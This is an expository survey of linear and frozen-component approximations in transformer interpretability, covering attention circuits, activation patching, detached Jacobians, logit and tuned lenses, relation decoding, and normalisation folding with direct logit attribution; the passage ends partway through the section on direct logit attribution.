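# How far linear and frozen-component approximations can be trusted in transformer interpretability

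## Which parts of a transformer are linear

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain this computation by identifying which parts of the network carried which information to the output. The parts interact nonlinearly, which makes their individual contributions hard to separate, so researchers often simplify the model. They hold some of the nonlinear quantities fixed at their values on one prompt, or replace them with linear estimates, and then explain the simplified model. Whether the explanation also holds for the original model depends on what the simplification removed.

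A function $f$ is linear if $f(ax + by) = a f(x) + b f(y)$, and affine if it is linear plus a constant. Linear functions are easier to analyze because, when the input is a sum of parts, the output is the sum of what each part produces alone. Products and ratios can't be divided this way. If an output is 3 × 4, we can't say how much of the 12 came from the 3.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the network from tokens to scores, and it starts with a lookup. The embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector of $d$ numbers per vocabulary token. If $t_i$ is a vector with a one in the slot of the token at position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the lookup is a matrix product, which is **linear**:

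$$x_i^{0} = W_E\, t_i$$

GPT-2, a small and much-studied language model, also adds a vector that encodes the position.

From here on each position has a running vector, the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its output. A layer consists of an attention block, made of several heads $h$ in parallel, and then an MLP block (a small feedforward network applied at each position separately):

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \sum_h h(x^{l-1})_i \qquad\quad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

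The additions to the residual stream are linear. This view of the architecture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes a completely linear residual stream as very unusual among neural networks. That description slightly overstates how linear transformers are, because it leaves out the normalisation step at the start of each block.

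That step, LayerNorm, keeps the vectors at a steady size:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu(x)}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

Here $\mu(x)$ and $\sigma(x)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $d$ entries of $x$, $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by $\gamma$ are both linear. The one **nonlinear** operation is the division by $\sigma(x)$, the *normalisation denominator*, because $\sigma(x)$ depends on $x$. Doubling $x$ doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same, whereas a linear map would double it. Llama 2 and other newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the centring and divides by the root mean square of the entries, so it is nonlinear for the same reason. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024)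 shows that if $\sigma(x)$ is held constant, LayerNorm becomes an affine map, which an analyst can multiply into the weight matrix that follows.

An attention head moves information from one position to another. With $\tilde{x}$ for the normalised residual stream and $d_h$ for the dimension of the head, the head at position $i$ computes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, \tilde{x}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} \qquad\quad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}} \qquad\quad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \tilde{x}_j$$

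The score $s_{ij}$ compares a query from position $i$ with a key from position $j$. It is **bilinear**, meaning that it is linear in $\tilde{x}_i$ for a fixed $\tilde{x}_j$ and linear in $\tilde{x}_j$ for a fixed $\tilde{x}_i$, so doubling both multiplies the score by four. The middle formula is the *softmax*, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, called the *attention pattern*. The softmax is **nonlinear**, and raising one token's score lowers the weight of every other token. In the third formula, the head multiplies the weights by vectors computed from the same residual stream. This product is also **nonlinear**, because both factors depend on the input.

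The MLP block multiplies by a matrix, applies a fixed curve $g$ (often one called GeLU) to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, \tilde{x})$$

Both weight matrices in an MLP are linear, but the activation function $g$ is nonlinear. Elhage and colleagues report that MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and acknowledge that GeLU prevents them from analyzing MLPs the way they analyze attention. Freezing the outputs of $g$ would make the block's output constant, so there would be no dependence on the input to explain. An MLP therefore needs some other treatment, such as a derivative or a trained substitute.

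At the end the model normalises once more and multiplies by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which gives one score, or *logit*, per vocabulary token:

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U\, \text{LN}(x_i^{L})$$

The map from the final residual stream to the logits is linear (strictly, affine) apart from the last normalisation denominator. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities, but many analysts measure the difference between two logits instead.

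Since the final residual stream is a sum, the logits are a sum as well. Ferrando and colleagues write them as one term for the token's own embedding plus one for each head and each MLP. Their formula leaves out the final normalisation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) note in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this omission puts the terms on the wrong scale in GPT-2 small, though the corrections they tried gave similar results. The sum also shows only what each head added to the logits, not how the head computed it, which depends on everything earlier in the network.

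### The two halves of an attention head

If the attention pattern is held fixed, the $A_{ij}$ in the third formula above are constants, and the head's output is a weighted sum of vectors, each multiplied by the same matrix $W_O W_V$. The output is then linear in the normalised residual stream, and affine in the residual stream itself if the normalisation denominators are also fixed. The rest of the head's computation produces the pattern, and its weights appear only in the matrix $W_Q^{\top} W_K$.

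Elhage and colleagues based their framework on this observation. They call $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ the *OV circuit* (output-value), which determines what a head copies from a token it attends to, and $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ the *QK circuit* (query-key), which determines where it attends. In a transformer with a single attention layer and no MLPs, each circuit gives a table with one entry for every pair of vocabulary tokens. $W_E^{\top} W_{QK} W_E$ scores each pair of attending and attended tokens, and $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ gives the effect of each attended token on each possible next token. With about 50,000 tokens, one such table has 2.5 billion entries. Because where a head attends and what it copies are separate factors, a single head that raises the probability of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found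 such errors in their small models.

Is it principled to study the two circuits apart? Their answer is a thought experiment. Run the model once and record every head's attention pattern. Run it again, this time forcing each head to use the recorded pattern whatever its scores would have been. In an attention-only model, with normalisation set aside, the logits of the second run are a linear function of the tokens. For two layers with one head each, the whole model is a product that multiplies out into four paths:

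$$W_U (I + H_2)(I + H_1) W_E = W_U W_E + W_U H_1 W_E + W_U H_2 W_E + W_U H_2 H_1 W_E$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ stand for the heads with their patterns frozen. Each path begins at the tokens and ends at the logits, and an analyst can study it separately. What no path contains is the effect of the first head on *where* the second one attends.

The split therefore divides the explanation into two jobs, which *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes as understanding the model's behaviour given the attention patterns, and then understanding why the model attends to those positions. Wang and colleagues had in effect worked in that order on GPT-2 small. They studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". For the first job, they tested what three heads near the end of the network, which attend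 strongly to "Mary", write when they attend to a name. They multiplied early residual stream vectors of names by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. They found that the heads copy names, since the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the second job, they looked for what shapes these heads' queries, and found four earlier heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, "John". The first job alone would give a correct explanation but leave out most of the reasoning.

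The attention score is bilinear in the query-side and key-side vectors, so it can be split exactly into contributions from their parts. If the query-side vector is a sum $a + b$ and the key-side vector is a sum $c + d$, the score is the sum of four terms, one for each pair. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parts. The attention pattern does not split in the same way, because the softmax that converts scores into the pattern is nonlinear.

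### Changing the model to see what matters

A decomposition alone gives little evidence about cause, so researchers also intervene on the model. The most common tool is *activation patching*: replacing one internal activation with its value from another input, rerunning the model, and seeing how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running "The Louvre is in", saving the output of one MLP, and inserting it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now leans towards "Paris" and away from "Rome", that MLP's output carries information about the landmark. The experiment takes three forward passes, one for each prompt and one with the patch. The result depends on the direction of patching. Patching from a prompt that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore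 the behaviour, and patching the other way tests whether the activation is necessary. If the behaviour requires two components, corrupting either one removes it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

*Ablation* overwrites an activation with a value that carries no information about the prompt, usually zero or an average over many prompts. For instance, one can set the output of a single head to zero and check whether GPT-2 still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". Zero is an arbitrary choice, since later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used averages instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both zeros and averages move the model too far from activations that could really occur, and prefers values from another input.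 *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) uses the term "ablation" more broadly, counting activation patching as one type.

Together, these interventions identify a *circuit*, a part of the network responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues' circuit for the "Mary" prompts contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. (The term "QK circuit" uses the word differently, for a pair of matrices inside one head.) *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit more cautiously, as a sparse subset of components or connections that recovers much of the full model's performance *under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure*. The last condition matters because a circuit that passes one such test may fail another.

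In a standard patching or ablation experiment, the model recomputes everything downstream of the change, including attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs. This is an *exact run*, the standard for judging approximations. Researchers use approximations for two reasons. Exact runs are slow because each activation tested needs its own run, and they measure an effect without breaking it into parts.

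### Three kinds of linear approximation

A *first-order gradient* approximation replaces the model with its tangent at one recorded input. The gradient is taken through every nonlinearity, including softmax and the normalization denominators, and the estimated effect of a change is the change times the gradient. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching*, uses this approximation to estimate the effects of many patches at once.

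A *frozen-component map* keeps chosen nonlinear factors at their recorded values and computes the rest as the model would. Freezing attention patterns and normalization denominators makes everything but the MLPs linear. Ameisen and colleagues use this approach to build attribution graphs, which trace linear effects through a model. The slopes of a frozen-component map differ from the model's true slopes because they omit every effect that would have passed through a frozen factor.

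A *linear map fitted to many inputs* is the same for every prompt. The analyst collects inputs and outputs of some part of the model and chooses the matrix and offset that predict the outputs with the smallest average squared error.

These approximations differ in where they are exact and how accurate they are farther away. The gradient is exact at the recorded input, and its error grows with the curvature of the model around that point. The frozen map is exact at the recorded input and at any other input, even a distant one, where the frozen factors would have the same values. The fitted map may not be exact at any input, and its average error applies only to inputs like those in the sample.

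For example, suppose a toy attention head divides its attention between an informative token, with score $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, and an opening token whose score and value vector are both zero. The attention weights are then 0.9 and 0.1, so the output is 0.9 times the informative token's value vector. If we multiply that token's residual stream vector by $s$, keeping the query fixed and ignoring normalisation, its score and value vector both scale by $s$, and the exact output becomes $s \cdot 9^s / (9^s + 1)$ times the original value vector. The last column gives the least-squares line fitted to the exact outputs at $s = -1, 0, 1$ and $2$.

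| Scale $s$ | Exact run | First-order gradient | Frozen pattern | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.10 | −1.30 | −0.90 | −0.38 |
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 1 (recorded) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.76 |

The gradient has a slope of 1.10 and the frozen map has a slope of 0.90. They differ by 0.20 because the frozen map omits the token's influence on its own attention weight. The gradient is more accurate close to the recorded run, and in this example it remains so even when the vector doubles. When the token is removed ($s = 0$), the frozen map is more accurate, because a zero vector contributes nothing at any attention weight. Both approximations fail badly if the vector's sign is reversed. The exact head then almost stops attending to the token, while the frozen head still copies it at nine tenths of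 full strength. The fitted line is wrong at every scale in the table, including the recorded one, but its largest error is smaller than that of either other approximation.

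## Replacing a layer or a whole model with a linear map

Freezing attention patterns and normalisation denominators leaves the MLPs nonlinear. Some researchers go further and replace a whole layer, or everything between the tokens and the final residual stream, with matrices. They can construct matrices that match the model exactly on one prompt, or fit matrices that approximate it on many.

### A map that is exact at one input

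Most nonlinear operations in a modern transformer multiply a vector by a factor that itself depends on the input. RMSNorm multiplies the residual stream by one over its denominator, and an attention head multiplies value vectors by its attention pattern. Activation functions have this form too. Swish, a relative of GeLU, is $\text{Swish}(z) = z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ here is the sigmoid, a smooth switch between 0 and 1. If the network has no bias terms, as is true of many models with public weights, all of this combines into

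$$f(x) = A(x)\,x$$

where $A(x)$ is a matrix whose entries depend on the input. At one recorded input $x^*$, $A(x^*)$ is a fixed table of numbers, and multiplying it by $x^*$ gives the model's output.

This matrix is not the model's Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input). By the product rule, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial x_k} = A_{ik}(x) + \sum_j \frac{\partial A_{ij}(x)}{\partial x_k}\, x_j$$

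The first term is the effect of changing the input while the factors stay fixed. The second is the effect of the factors changing with the input. Automatic differentiation software has a command, "detach", that treats a quantity as a constant when computing derivatives. Detaching the nonlinear factors removes the second term from the derivative without changing the forward pass.

Swish shows how much can go missing. Its detached slope is $\sigma(x)$, and its true slope is $\sigma(x) + x\,\sigma(x)(1 - \sigma(x))$.

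| Input $x$ | Output | Detached slope | True slope | True slope × $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.09 | 0.18 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.18 |

The detached slope times $x$ gives the output in every row. But at −2 the detached slope has the wrong sign. A small increase in the input lowers the output, while the detached map predicts a rise.

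Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, applied this to entire language models. He detached the variance term in the normalisation layers, the gate in the activation functions and the softmax output in attention. Because he froze only the gate, the MLP's output still depends on its input. The result is one matrix per input token, and the output is the sum of each matrix times its token's embedding:

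$$y^* = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x^*)\; x_i^*$$

Here $J_i^{+}$ is Golden's *detached Jacobian*, and $y^*$ is the vector that the unembedding turns into logits. He tested Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, with further demonstrations on Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a DeepSeek distillation. The relative error of the reconstruction was below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), covers models up to a compressed Llama 3.3 70B and reports errors around $10^{-6}$ in single precision and $10^{-3}$ in half precision. The error shrinks in step with the precision of the arithmetic, which shows that it is rounding error. There should be no other error, because the reconstruction is an algebraic identity.

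Golden also multiplied the ordinary Jacobian by the input and found that the product was far from the output. This is expected, because RMSNorm's output doesn't change when its input is scaled up or down, so its ordinary Jacobian multiplied by its input is zero (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator). The usual tangent approximation adds an offset, $f(x^*) - J x^*$, which makes it exact at the recorded input too, so Golden's result doesn't show that the detached map is more accurate. The detached map's advantage is that it needs no offset, so the output divides completely among the input tokens.

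He then computed the matrices' singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each map one input direction to one output direction. The *stable rank*, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, estimates how many pieces matter. Over 100 short phrases, it averaged 1.01 for the first token in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B, so a single piece accounts for almost all of that token's matrix. The directions often decode to sensible words. For example, Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most" after "The bridge out of Marin is the", and the leading output directions decode to words such as "most" and "first".

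Such a map applies only to the prompt it was computed for. Golden writes that a short distance away in the space of input embeddings, the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different because the manifold is highly curved". He contrasts this with bias-free networks that use ReLU, an activation function made of two straight pieces. In those networks, $A(x)$ is constant within a region of inputs, so the second term of the derivative is zero and one matrix works for the whole region. A transformer has no such regions, and Golden calls it "pointwise" linear because every input needs its own matrices.

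Golden adds that the neighbourhood may matter less for language models, because real inputs are always embeddings of actual tokens. This is a fair reason not to care about tiny perturbations, but analysts usually want to ask questions such as whether the answer would change if a word were different. Changing a word replaces one token's embedding with another's, which is a larger move than the one he warns about. The frozen map would give the right answer only if the gates, patterns and denominators kept their values after the swap, or if their changes happened to cancel.

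### Why an exact reconstruction is weak evidence

An error of $10^{-13}$ doesn't show that the matrices describe how the model works, because almost any function can pass this test, even a sine wave. If $g(0) = 0$, then $g(z) = \frac{g(z)}{z} \cdot z$ for every nonzero $z$, so freezing the fraction at its value for a given $z$ produces a linear map that is exact at that $z$.

Many other matrices reconstruct the output at $x^*$ as well as $A(x^*)$ does. Llama 3.2 3B has embeddings of length 3,072, so requiring a matrix to send one given vector to one given output imposes 3,072 equations on about 9.4 million entries. If $M$ is any matrix with $M x^* = 0$, then $A(x^*) + M$ gives the same output at $x^*$ as $A(x^*)$, but depending on $M$, it can give any output for an input in another direction.

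One of these matrices takes no knowledge of the network to write down:

$$B = \frac{y^* \, x^{*\top}}{\lVert x^* \rVert^2}$$

The matrix $B$ sends $x^*$ exactly to $y^*$. Its stable rank is exactly 1, its input direction decodes to the input token, and its output direction decodes to the predicted token. So low rank and a leading direction that decodes to the prediction do not together show that a map has captured the model's computation. A prompt of several tokens allows even more such maps, because one can divide $y^*$ among the tokens in any proportions and build a matrix like $B$ for each share. The reconstruction error is zero regardless of which tokens the output is attributed to.

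Unlike $B$, Golden's matrices come from the model's own weights. Exact reconstruction doesn't force their stable rank to be near 1, so the low stable rank is a real finding about the frozen maps. Their smaller singular vectors also carry content that $B$ lacks. In Qwen 3 14B, the words "bridge", "highway" and "exit" appear among them from about layer 25. But the low stable rank describes each matrix separately. Since the matrices differ between inputs, a model could use a nearly one-dimensional map on every prompt and still use many dimensions across all prompts.

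The choice of what to freeze is partly arbitrary, because a product doesn't determine how to divide credit between its factors. The MLPs in Llama 3 multiply two vectors entry by entry, $\text{Swish}(Wx) \odot (Zx)$. Golden's earlier version freezes the whole first factor, so the input enters only through the matrix $Z$. One could instead freeze $Zx$ and the sigmoid inside Swish, so that the input enters only through $W$. Both maps are exact at the recorded input, but they depend on different directions in it.

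A better test applies the map to inputs other than the one where it is exact. In a pilot experiment of this sort, Golden computed the detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and mixed the result into that prompt's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". The other two examples are more strained (Llama 3.1 8B described a trail in the Grand Canyon called the "Bright Golden Gate Bridge"). Golden takes the steering as validation that the matrices capture real semantic content. But a matrix dominated by one output direction sends most inputs to some multiple of that direction, and the matrix $B$ would do the same. The experiment is better evidence that the output direction means "Golden Gate Bridge" than that the map describes how the model processes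 its input.

### How linear is a single layer?

A linear map fitted across many inputs has to work across them, not just at one. The simplest target is a single block or layer. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) breaks a transformer's embeddings into a sum of contributions and finds that only the feedforward (MLP) term resists a linear treatment, since the other nonlinear steps reduce to scalar corrections. The paper therefore fits a least-squares linear map from each feedforward block's input to its output and scores the fit by $r^2$, the share of variance explained. It finds that the blocks do not behave linearly, which it considers unsurprising because without the feedforward terms the model would be just a sum of static embeddings and bags of words.

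*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It measures how well a linear transformation maps the embeddings at one layer to those at the next, in models including GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM. The similarity score was 0.99, where 1 would be perfect.

The two results concern different quantities. A layer's output is the residual stream it received plus whatever the layer added, $x^{l} = x^{l-1} + g(x^{l-1})$, and the first term is linear whatever $g$ does. If the addition is a tenth as long as the stream and unrelated to it, the identity map, which copies the input, already accounts for about 99% of the squared length of the output. A score based on that share would be near 0.99 even if $g$ were random noise. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the linearity falls when they remove the residual component, and they attribute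 this to the consistently small norm of what each layer adds. So the 0.99 mostly measures how little one layer changes the stream. The computation happens in those small additions, since without them the stream at the last position would hold only the embedding of the last token.

In a more demanding test, they also deleted some of the most linear blocks or replaced them with linear approximations, and found no significant effect on the loss. Unlike the similarity score, this test measures the model's behaviour. But it covers only selected blocks, and if a model works just as well without a block, then successfully replacing it with a linear approximation is little evidence that the block was linear. It would be more informative to find blocks that the model needs but that a linear approximation can replace.

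### Fitting a map to all the remaining layers

A single map can also replace every layer after a given point. The oldest version, the *logit lens*, was proposed in 2020 by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist and has no fitted parameters. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to get token predictions. In effect, this sets the output of all later layers to zero.

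*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how badly the logit lens can fail. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens was also biased, systematically giving some words more probability than the final layer does. Averaged over many positions, its distribution differed from the model's by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

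Their *tuned lens* inserts a learned affine map before the unembedding, with a separate matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\, \text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The offset stands in for the average contribution of the missing layers, which the logit lens sets to zero. The matrix corrects for differences in how the model represents the same information at different depths. Belrose and colleagues start each matrix at the identity and train it for 250 steps, on about 65 million tokens in total, to bring the lens's predicted distribution close to the final layer's. Training toward the model's own prediction, rather than the correct next word, removes one reason the lens might learn things that the model hasn't.

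On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and much lower perplexity, meaning it gave the actual next tokens higher probability. A map trained at one layer usually worked at nearby layers with modestly worse results. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Compared with a lens trained for Vicuna, they were at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on one dataset and not significantly worse on another.

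These results show that an affine map can recover much of the model's eventual prediction from an intermediate layer, but not whether the model reaches that prediction in the same way. Belrose and colleagues tested this by intervention. They searched for the directions in the residual stream that most influence the lens, removed them from the model's own activations and ran the remaining layers. These directions tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output too, so the lens relies at least in part on features that the model uses. However, the training objective doesn't require the lens to reproduce the model's steps. If the stream at layer 20 holds both the intermediate result of a calculation and cues that correlate with the final answer, a map trained to predict the answer will favour the cues.

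### One matrix for one relation

A narrower aim is to replace the later layers for a single type of question. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied facts made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They tested whether one affine map per relation could convert the intermediate-layer residual stream at the subject's last token into the final-layer state from which the model predicts the object.

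They built the map from derivatives. Let $F(s)$ be the final state as a function of the subject's representation $s$, within a prompt that expresses the relation. For each of eight example subjects they computed the Jacobian of $F$, and then averaged:

$$W = \text{mean}_i\, J_i \qquad\quad b = \text{mean}_i\,\big[F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big] \qquad\quad \hat{o} = \beta W s + b$$

These are true Jacobians, which include the second term of the product rule. Averaging them gives a map that is no longer exact at each example but is meant to be approximately right for the whole relation.

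Hernandez and colleagues found that the averaged slope underestimates how much the output changes from subject to subject, so they multiply $W$ by a constant $\beta$ greater than 1, chosen once for each model. They link the problem to layer normalisation, which discards the scale of its input. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) explain that without $\beta$, the map returns much the same object for every subject. The prediction is the sum of an average answer shared by all subjects and a part specific to each one, and the shared part dominates when $W$ is left unscaled.

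Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, mostly on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and kept only the facts that the model got right. They define faithfulness as the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. A linear regression fitted to the same number of examples did worse, as expected, because eight input-output pairs barely constrain a matrix with thousands of columns, whereas each Jacobian gives the slope in every direction. Applying the method to the subject's initial embedding also did worse. The early layers' processing is therefore essential, and only the later retrieval of a fact from the representation they produce looks linear.

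Hernandez and colleagues found that no linear method they tried exceeded 6% for the relation between a company and its CEO, even though the model itself could produce the correct answers. They conclude that the model must decode such facts nonlinearly.

They also tested the maps by intervention. If $W$ describes how the model gets from subject to object, its inverse should show how to change the subject's representation to get a different object. To change Miles Davis's trumpet to Cat Stevens's guitar, they computed $\Delta s = W^{-1}(o' - o)$, added it to the representation of "Miles Davis" and ran the rest of the model. They used a low-rank approximation of the inverse because the exact inverse amplifies noise. An edit counts as successful if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction. They report that such edits can control the model's output. This is stronger evidence than matching predictions,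 because the model itself computes the output after the edit, and there is no particular reason the edit would work if the map merely correlated with the answers.

Rohweder and colleagues found the same spread across relations on OLMo-3-7B, a newer model, with 87.5% faithfulness for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. They then tried to predict faithfulness without using the relation. They took the averaged Jacobian for the neutral prompt "{} is known for", computed on other entities of the same type, applied it to each subject, and checked how highly the model's answer ranked. Across 28 relations, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.74 with faithfulness. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out any one type of subject, and the association appeared in all seven models they tried. On this account, whether a relation decodes linearly depends largely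 on how prominent the answer already is in the model's representation of the subject, and a capital is more prominent for a country than a father is for a person.

A person's university decoded much better than the score predicted, but faithfulness is measured only on the first token of the answer, and for 54 of the 91 people that token was "University". A map that ignored its input and always returned "University" would have been 59% faithful. The gender associated with a first name also decoded better than predicted, but that relation has only two possible answers. High faithfulness on such relations is weak evidence that the map has captured anything specific to the subject. Performance on new subjects could also be lower than the OLMo figures, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ for each relation using the same subjects on which they report the results.

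Rohweder and colleagues summarise other follow-up work that is consistent with this. Merullo and colleagues (2025) found the maps more faithful when subject and object often appear together in the training data. Valer and colleagues (2026) found that linearity varies between models, between layers and even between phrasings of the same relation. The variation between phrasings matters most for anyone who wants to reuse a map, because one estimated from "plays the" may not work on a prompt that words the relation differently.

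### Averaging over all contexts

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, drop the restriction to one relation. Their *Jacobian lens* averages the derivative of the final residual stream with respect to the stream at layer $\ell$, over 1,000 prompts and over pairs of positions:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

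The lens multiplies an activation by $J_\ell$, normalises the result and applies the unembedding to rank the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity. A derivative from one prompt would mix a general tendency to produce a word with how the model uses the activation in that prompt. Averaging over prompts keeps mainly the general tendency.

Gurnee and colleagues worked mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, they told it to evaluate $3^2 - 2$ silently while copying an unrelated sentence, and their lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. They found that the tuned lens tended to skip ahead to the output on prompts with hidden intermediate steps. They attribute this to its objective, which is correlational, whereas theirs is causal. They also found the plain logit lens, despite its bias, more useful than the tuned lens for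 seeing these steps. So a lens that predicts the output more accurately can still be less useful for studying how the model computes it.

Their main validation is an intervention. They asked the model to pick an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the component of the activations along the chosen item's lens vector with an equal component along another item's, for example to change "Soccer" to "Rugby", and ran the rest of the forward pass as normal. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They then compared this with ordinary concept vectors, which they computed by recording the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average over 100 other concepts. They split each concept vector into the part that a combination of 16 lens vectors could express and the remainder.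 The first part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance but succeeded in 59% of trials, while the remainder, rescaled to the same size, succeeded in 5%.

Some of that gap is expected, because Gurnee and colleagues choose the vectors for their average effect on output tokens. The experiment also shows that the effect survives a large change on a specific prompt, with every later layer recomputed, which a derivative alone does not guarantee. This validates the lens as a way to find influential directions but not as a replacement for the later layers, because the experiment doesn't test whether $J_\ell h_\ell$ is close to the model's actual final state. A small number of lens vectors never accounts for more than 10% of an activation's variance. Readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and the basic lens can only identify concepts that fit in a single token.

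Gurnee and colleagues also recomputed the Jacobians with attention patterns frozen, which removes the patterns' contribution to the second term in the product rule. Their qualitative results stayed the same. But an average over 1,000 prompts can hide large effects on any one of them, so this result doesn't justify freezing the pattern to explain a single prompt.

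## Freezing the normalisation layers

The normalisation denominator is the simplest nonlinearity to freeze, because it is a single number for each position at each normalisation step. It also links almost every part of the network to every later part. Any component that changes the length of the residual stream changes the denominator, and so rescales everything that later components read, even those otherwise unrelated to it. Freezing the denominators removes all of these links.

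### Folding the weights and recording the denominator

After LayerNorm, a block multiplies the result by a weight matrix $W$ and adds an offset $b$. Subtracting the mean is itself a matrix product, with $C = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}$, so we can write the whole step as

$$W\,\text{LN}(x) + b \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\,\underbrace{W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C}_{W'}\;x \;+\; \underbrace{W\beta + b}_{b'}$$

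*Weight folding* means computing $W'$ and $b'$ once and using them in place of $W$ and $b$. It only rearranges the formula, so it is exact for every input. For RMSNorm, the formula does not include the matrix $C$.

To handle the remaining term, the denominator $\sigma(x)$, the analyst runs the model on a prompt, records the denominator at every position and normalisation step, and treats these values as constants. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the same method to transformers that generate images. It recomputes the mean, keeps the recorded denominators, and obtains contributions that sum exactly to the quantity being explained, apart from a constant.

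### Direct logit attribution

The best-known use of a frozen denominator is at the last normalisation step, just before the unembedding. The final residual stream $r$ is a sum of components $c_k$ (the embedding and the output of each head and MLP). If $w_t$ is the row of the folded unembedding for token $t$, and $\sigma^*$ is the recorded denominator, then

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_k \frac{w_t \cdot c_k}{\sigma^*} + b'_t$$

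Each term in the sum is the *direct logit attribution* of one component. To explain the difference between two logits, we use the difference between their rows.

The offset $b'_t$ belongs to no component, and it can be large. On the "Mary" and "John" prompts, Nanda found that the folded bias raises John's logit by about 1 relative to Mary's, while the total difference between the two logits is about 3. He cancelled the bias by averaging over pairs of prompts in which the names swap roles.

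All components at a position share one normalisation denominator, so it can't change their ranking for a given token. It does affect comparisons between prompts, or between positions in one prompt.

The exact counterpart is to subtract the component from the final residual stream, normalise again, and see how much the logit changes:

$$\text{DE}(c) = w_t \cdot \left( \frac{r}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{r - c}{\sigma(r - c)} \right)$$

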